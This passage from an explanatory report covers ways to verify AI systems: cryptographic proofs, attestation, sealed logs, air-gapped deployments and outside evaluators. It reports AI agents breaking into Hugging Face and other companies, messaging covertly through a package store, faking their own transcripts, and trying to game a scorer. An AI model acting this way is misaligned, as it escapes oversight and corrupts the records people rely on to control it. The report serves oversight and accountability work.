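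Running a model means doing a long series of simple calculations. The developer's software expresses the calculations behind an answer as equations, then produces a short proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. The developer could fake a proof only by breaking the underlying cryptography.

The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower, and Jin and colleagues call its overhead prohibitive. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the answer, a one-second answer would need about 17 minutes of extra computing.

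A service might not have to prove every answer, though. Suppose it agrees to prove any past answer that an auditor selects, but secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. It can't produce valid proofs for the cheaper model's answers. If the auditor selects 30 answers at random, the chance that the service escapes detection is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 17 minutes each, the 30 proofs would take about 8.5 hours. Because each proof depends on the exact weights, these checks would also detect a swap to an earlier release of the same model, which the statistical tests of hosted models can miss completely.

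As with attestation, the proof covers only what the developer includes. If the equations describe the model but not the filter, the service can run without the filter and still produce valid proofs.

### Hashes, records and escrow

A proposal from August 2026 would combine these tools so that outsiders could eventually check a closed model's published safety tests. It has three parts:

- **Identity.** The name of each released version would include a hash of that version, so a company couldn't serve two different models as "Model 4.5".
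- **Record.** The developer would run the safety tests for its model card inside an enclave, which would sign a record of the inputs and the complete transcripts.
- **Escrow.** The developer would deposit a copy of the deployed system and commit in advance to when it becomes public. That might be when freely available models are already at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks.

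Once the copy is public, outsiders could hash it, compare the hash with the one in the name, and rerun the tests to see whether they get the recorded transcripts. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular answers.

The hash in the name is only the developer's claim until someone can check it, either through attestation or after the copy is released. Outsiders also need the system to always give the same answer to the same input so that they can compare transcripts exactly. Rounding differences between chips can prevent this, so the developer would have to design for repeatability before running the tests.

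A complete transcript of one test run also doesn't show how many other runs there were. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. Suppose a model gives a violating answer to 1% of requests, and the developer runs a 500-request test ten times. If the violations occur at random, there is about a 73% chance that at least one run shows a rate of 0.4% or lower. The developer could publish that run with a genuine attestation. To prevent this, the enclave would have to log every test when it starts, before anyone knows the result.

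The escrowed copy must contain the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights, or outsiders can check only the bare model. Nobody can recall the copy once it is public, so somebody must first judge whether freely available models have caught up with it in every area of risk. If catching up takes two years, outsiders could show in 2028 that a refusal rate published in 2026 was false. Few people may still be using the model by then, but a developer that expects the check has a reason to report its figures honestly.

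## What can still be checked when the system is air-gapped or closed to the public?

Most ways of checking a running system require a connection to it. A tester who suspects that a service has swapped its model has to send prompts to the service, and an iPhone that checks Apple's servers has to reach them. Nobody outside an air-gapped network can do either. How much outsiders can still learn depends largely on whether they can get the same model elsewhere.

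### Who can do what on an isolated network

If a hospital runs an open-weight model on an internal network with no outside connection, anyone else can still download the same weights. If a defence ministry pays a vendor to install a closed model on the ministry's classified network, only the vendor and the ministry have that model, and the ministry may not be able to inspect its weights.

| | The hospital's open-weight model | The ministry's closed model |
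|---|---|---|
| Who can query the running system? | Hospital staff | Cleared users, and the vendor's staff if the ministry admits them |
| Who can test the same weights elsewhere? | Anyone | The vendor and testers it chooses |
| Who sees the logs? | The hospital | The ministry, and the vendor only by agreement |
| Who can report an incident? | Hospital staff, who may tell the model's developer or the public | Cleared users, whom secrecy rules may forbid to tell anyone outside |
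| Who can update it? | The hospital, which can also retrain the model | The vendor makes the update and the ministry installs it |

Outsiders can measure how often the hospital's model refuses harmful requests by testing their own copy of it. Their results apply to the hospital's copy as long as the hospital hasn't retrained it, though outsiders don't know what system prompt, filters or tools the hospital uses. They have no copy of the ministry's model to test. If the vendor also sells a public version, they can test that, but they can't tell how closely it matches the ministry's.

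Isolation also removes people who might notice a failure by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose security team noticed the intrusion. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that nobody detected those break-ins when they happened and the public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI.) If a model misbehaves inside a classified network, there may be no outside victim to report it.

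A claim that a network is isolated can be false. Anthropic's models reached the internet because a contractor had connected a test environment to it by mistake. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. Isolated sites often keep such a store, because their computers can't download packages from the internet. Neither company's test environment was a physically separate network, which is harder to escape, but reviewers of an isolated site would still want to check both routes.

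### Microsoft, Google and the US defence department

Microsoft provided an early example of the ministry's arrangement. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no connection to the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. According to Microsoft, only the US government could reach the network. The model was static, meaning it could read the files users gave it but didn't learn from them. This helps reviewers because test results stay valid until somebody replaces the model, though its faults also remain until then.

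Google sells a similar service, Google Distributed Cloud, to customers generally. It can run on machines in the customer's own building with no connection to Google or the internet, and in August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version. Google, a partner company or the customer operates the machines, depending on the arrangement. Google uses GPU enclaves to protect both the customer's data and its own model, so the customer can query Gemini but can't examine its weights.

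A dispute in early 2026 led to unusually detailed statements about what a vendor can do on a classified network. The US defence department was using Anthropic's Claude on classified systems and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

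Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a court declaration that the company had no back door or kill switch. He said its staff couldn't log in to the department's systems or see what users typed, and that it could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved.

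OpenAI made its own agreement with the department at the end of February and described having much more control. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run and update its own safety filters, and keep cleared OpenAI staff involved. It claimed these measures would let it independently verify that the department respected its limits, which also covered domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

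Both accounts may be accurate, because a vendor that runs its own filters in a classified cloud can see more than a vendor whose model runs on someone else's system. But Anthropic had a legal interest in showing that it had little control, and OpenAI was defending its agreement to a sceptical public. Outsiders can't check either account. If Ramasamy is right, Anthropic's restrictions depended on the contract and on what Claude was trained to refuse, since the company couldn't see whether anyone broke them.

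### What people can carry across the gap

Even an air-gapped site needs new software, which staff bring in on a disk or send through a device that passes data in only one direction. Staff can also carry evidence out if the site's rules allow it.

Files with digital signatures are the easiest to check. The publisher signs each release with a secret key, and the site obtains the matching public key in advance. Staff can then verify the signature offline and compare the file's hash with the published one. This proves who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a dangerous file, as Jia Tan did with the backdoored releases of XZ Utils.

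The site can also bring in a public test suite, run it on the complete system and send out the score. Outsiders have to trust that the site ran the suite properly, but they can partly check this if the model has open weights. Suppose they run 2,000 test requests on their own copy with the site's published prompt and filter, and count 20 violations. If the site ran the same system with the same settings and grader, it should also get about 20, give or take nine. A report of 70 would mean something differs. A report of 20 would be consistent with an honest test, but the site could have copied the outsiders' number.

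Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, can work without a network connection if someone carries the messages by hand. If an outsider gives the site a random number on Monday and receives a signed report containing it on Friday, the outsider knows that the chip produced the report between those days and can compare the software measurement in it with the published one. The report doesn't show what the chip ran afterwards. People inside the site can also check attestations, but someone has to bring in an up-to-date list of the keys that the chip maker has withdrawn. The site's operators also have the physical access to the machines that attacks such as TEE.fail require.

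A sealed log lets a site commit to its records without revealing them. The system adds each new entry to a chain of hashes:

hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

The site can keep its log as a hash chain, in which each hash depends on every entry before it. It sends out only the latest hash, perhaps once a day, and keeps the entries secret. An authorised inspector who later visits can recompute the chain from the full log and compare it with the hashes sent out earlier. If the site has deleted or rewritten an entry, every later hash will differ. The inspector can also draw entries at random, so the site can't choose which ones to show. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no violation, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all logged conversations contain one.

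The chain protects only what reached the log. A site could run a second, unlogged copy of the system. The AI system might also corrupt the record before it is sealed, and the sealed log would then preserve the false entries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to edit or fake their own transcripts, and some made it look as though they had run a different command. Investigators found such fakes, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

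### Sixty days to fix a filter

A correction may be slow to arrive, as in this example involving the hypothetical agency that published its filter. A researcher discovers that the filter ignores every request written in Portuguese and reports the flaw to the project's maintainers. The times below are invented and assume that everyone does their job.

| Step | Who does it | Days taken | Day completed | Can outsiders see it? |
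|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Maintainers | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Write the fix and publish a signed release | Maintainers | 7 | 12 | Yes |
| Notice the release at the monthly check | Agency staff with internet access | 18 | 30 | No |
| Scan it and approve it for transfer | Agency's security team | 5 | 35 | No |
| Carry it in and verify the signature | Agency's security team | 1 | 36 | No |
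| Test it with the closed model | Staff on the isolated network | 10 | 46 | No |
| Install it at the next maintenance date | Staff on the isolated network | 14 | 60 | No |

The maintainers finish the correction on day 12, but the agency's users don't get it until day 60. During those 48 days, anyone who reads the project's change history can learn that Portuguese requests get past the old filter. Isolation limits who can use that knowledge against the agency to people on its network, but those are the people the filter is meant to stop from getting help with forged documents.

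The agency could shorten the wait by asking the maintainers to warn it privately before they publish. It could check for releases daily and keep an emergency procedure for safety fixes. Skipping the tests on the isolated network would be unwise, since a filter updated to recognise Portuguese might also block legitimate work in Portuguese.

If the filter runs in an enclave, the agency could prove that it had installed the fix by releasing a fresh attestation with the new filter's measurement.

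A correction takes more steps if somebody inside finds the flaw. Their report may quote classified material, so a security officer has to review it before it can leave. If the officer refuses, the maintainers never hear about the flaw, and every other organisation using the filter still has the flaw. If the flaw is in the closed model, only the vendor can fix it.

### How much access authorised reviewers get

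When the public can't examine a system, the operator or developer can still let selected outsiders examine it under confidentiality terms. People often call this "external testing", but the testers' access can range from a chat window to on-site work at the developer's office.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide such access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They define three levels:

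| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box (outputs only) | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box (some internal signals) | Substantial | A model much more capable than the last one |
| AL3 | White-box (everything, including retraining) | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the results |

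The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match three standards the code mentions (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods), but this interpretation is not official.

Better access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability. More time and information also make testers less likely to overestimate a danger, because they can rerun tests and find faults in them. Testers often have very little time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators have more than 20 business days to test a model.

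More access also brings security risks. Testers who work with a model's safety filters learn how to bypass them, and even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks as other industries do, with screened staff, on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of which files each visitor opened. A classified site could use the same measures, and probably has most of them already.

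The three levels cover tests of a model, but many safety claims are about a company's conduct, such as a promise to restrict who can use a dangerous model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader review for leading developers, defined as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an assessment of systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor might examine how a company uses its models internally, how it protects the weights, and who can overrule a safety decision.

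The proposal grades audits by how much readers can rely on their conclusions. At AAL-1, the lowest of four AI Assurance Levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

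An audit conclusion can become misleading within days if the company changes the system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. A static model on an isolated network would need fewer new audits than a chatbot whose operator changes its prompt every week. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in there being more of it. They also know better than most people what companies refuse to show.)

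### METR inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what authorised outsiders can find. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026 investigating what the agents had done and why.

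For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' private reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Many were looking for a way to make the automated scorer accept a solution to an impossible task, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early commentary, including Freedman and Hadfield's, had said the models were after the test's answers. Hugging Face could see the intrusion from its side, but only someone with the transcripts could have corrected that explanation.

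The researchers' first visit lasted two days. They then raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back. After their second report noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. If the arrangement had ended after the first visit, they would have based their conclusions on less complete data.

They still couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

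OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. The scope excluded OpenAI's response to the incident, its plans for preventing another, and a later breach of its infrastructure by its agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 snippets, although the private version had over 100. The published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

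Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers who need a company's invitation will always have some reason to be tactful, a pressure that people who have downloaded open weights don't face.

METR has since proposed fuller investigations of such incidents, in which investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, these investigations could take weeks or months.

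### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give METR such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices.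 It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. In the table, reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score.

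| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to the model's architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
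| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI arrangements go beyond ordinary outside testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

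The evaluators' access is also less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot, due to start in early December, is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said that evaluators may ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

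A more basic gap is that none of the four OpenAI projects is meant to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator. The pilots may therefore reveal a lot about OpenAI's models and training without testing whether the company keeps its promises about its own conduct.

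### Who chooses the reviewers and what they may publish

A developer that picks its own reviewers can avoid the ones most likely to criticise it. Even without picking sympathetic reviewers, it can influence the result by deciding which incident they study or which staff they meet. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, makes this objection to OpenAI's programme in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). California's attorney general, who has also sued the company, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, even a perfect investigation of that attack would reveal little about the other 79 incidents.

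Business ties are a related worry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but a damning report could still hurt its business with Anthropic.

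Confidentiality terms determine how much of a finding reaches the public. METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Newer terms allow more disclosure. Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from a report but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

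Too little time or access can leave reviewers unable to vouch for the version of a system that people use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own tests confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI, an expert government body that had examined the system, couldn't properly test the final configuration.

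Companies reply that some evidence can't safely be public. Anthropic says some of its evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows this material to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues agree that many relevant details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. The argument is convincing for something like a list of prompts that defeat a weapons filter, since publishing it would cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent. It is weaker for commercial secrets, because a developer can call almost anything commercially sensitive. Neither reason for secrecy justifies letting the developer choose the reviewer.

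Invited reviewers sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and crude to be much evidence about the risk. METR published this in May, and Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. This shows that a critical report needn't end the relationship, though it is only one case.

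OpenAI also wants evaluators to give it time to fix what they find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, but isolated customers need longer to install a fix. In the example of the agency's filter, the agency installed the fix 48 days after it became public, so a deadline based on the developer's repair time would expire while the agency was still exposed.

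Access alone doesn't make a review reliable, because the science of testing is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

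All the arrangements so far are voluntary, but an Illinois law will require AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks. A company can't call off a legally required audit when it expects a bad result. But the requirement alone doesn't make the auditor independent or competent, so the rules on who selects and pays the auditor matter as much as the requirement.

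Such audits also take place at the developer, which may not know how a customer has configured the model on an isolated network. To check the installed system, an auditor would need the customer's permission and, at a classified site, security clearance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include auditing requirements in their purchasing rules, with particularly strong ones for areas such as defence. A ministry could then make an audit of the installed system a condition of the contract, and publish the auditor's conclusion with a hash of the model without releasing any conversations.
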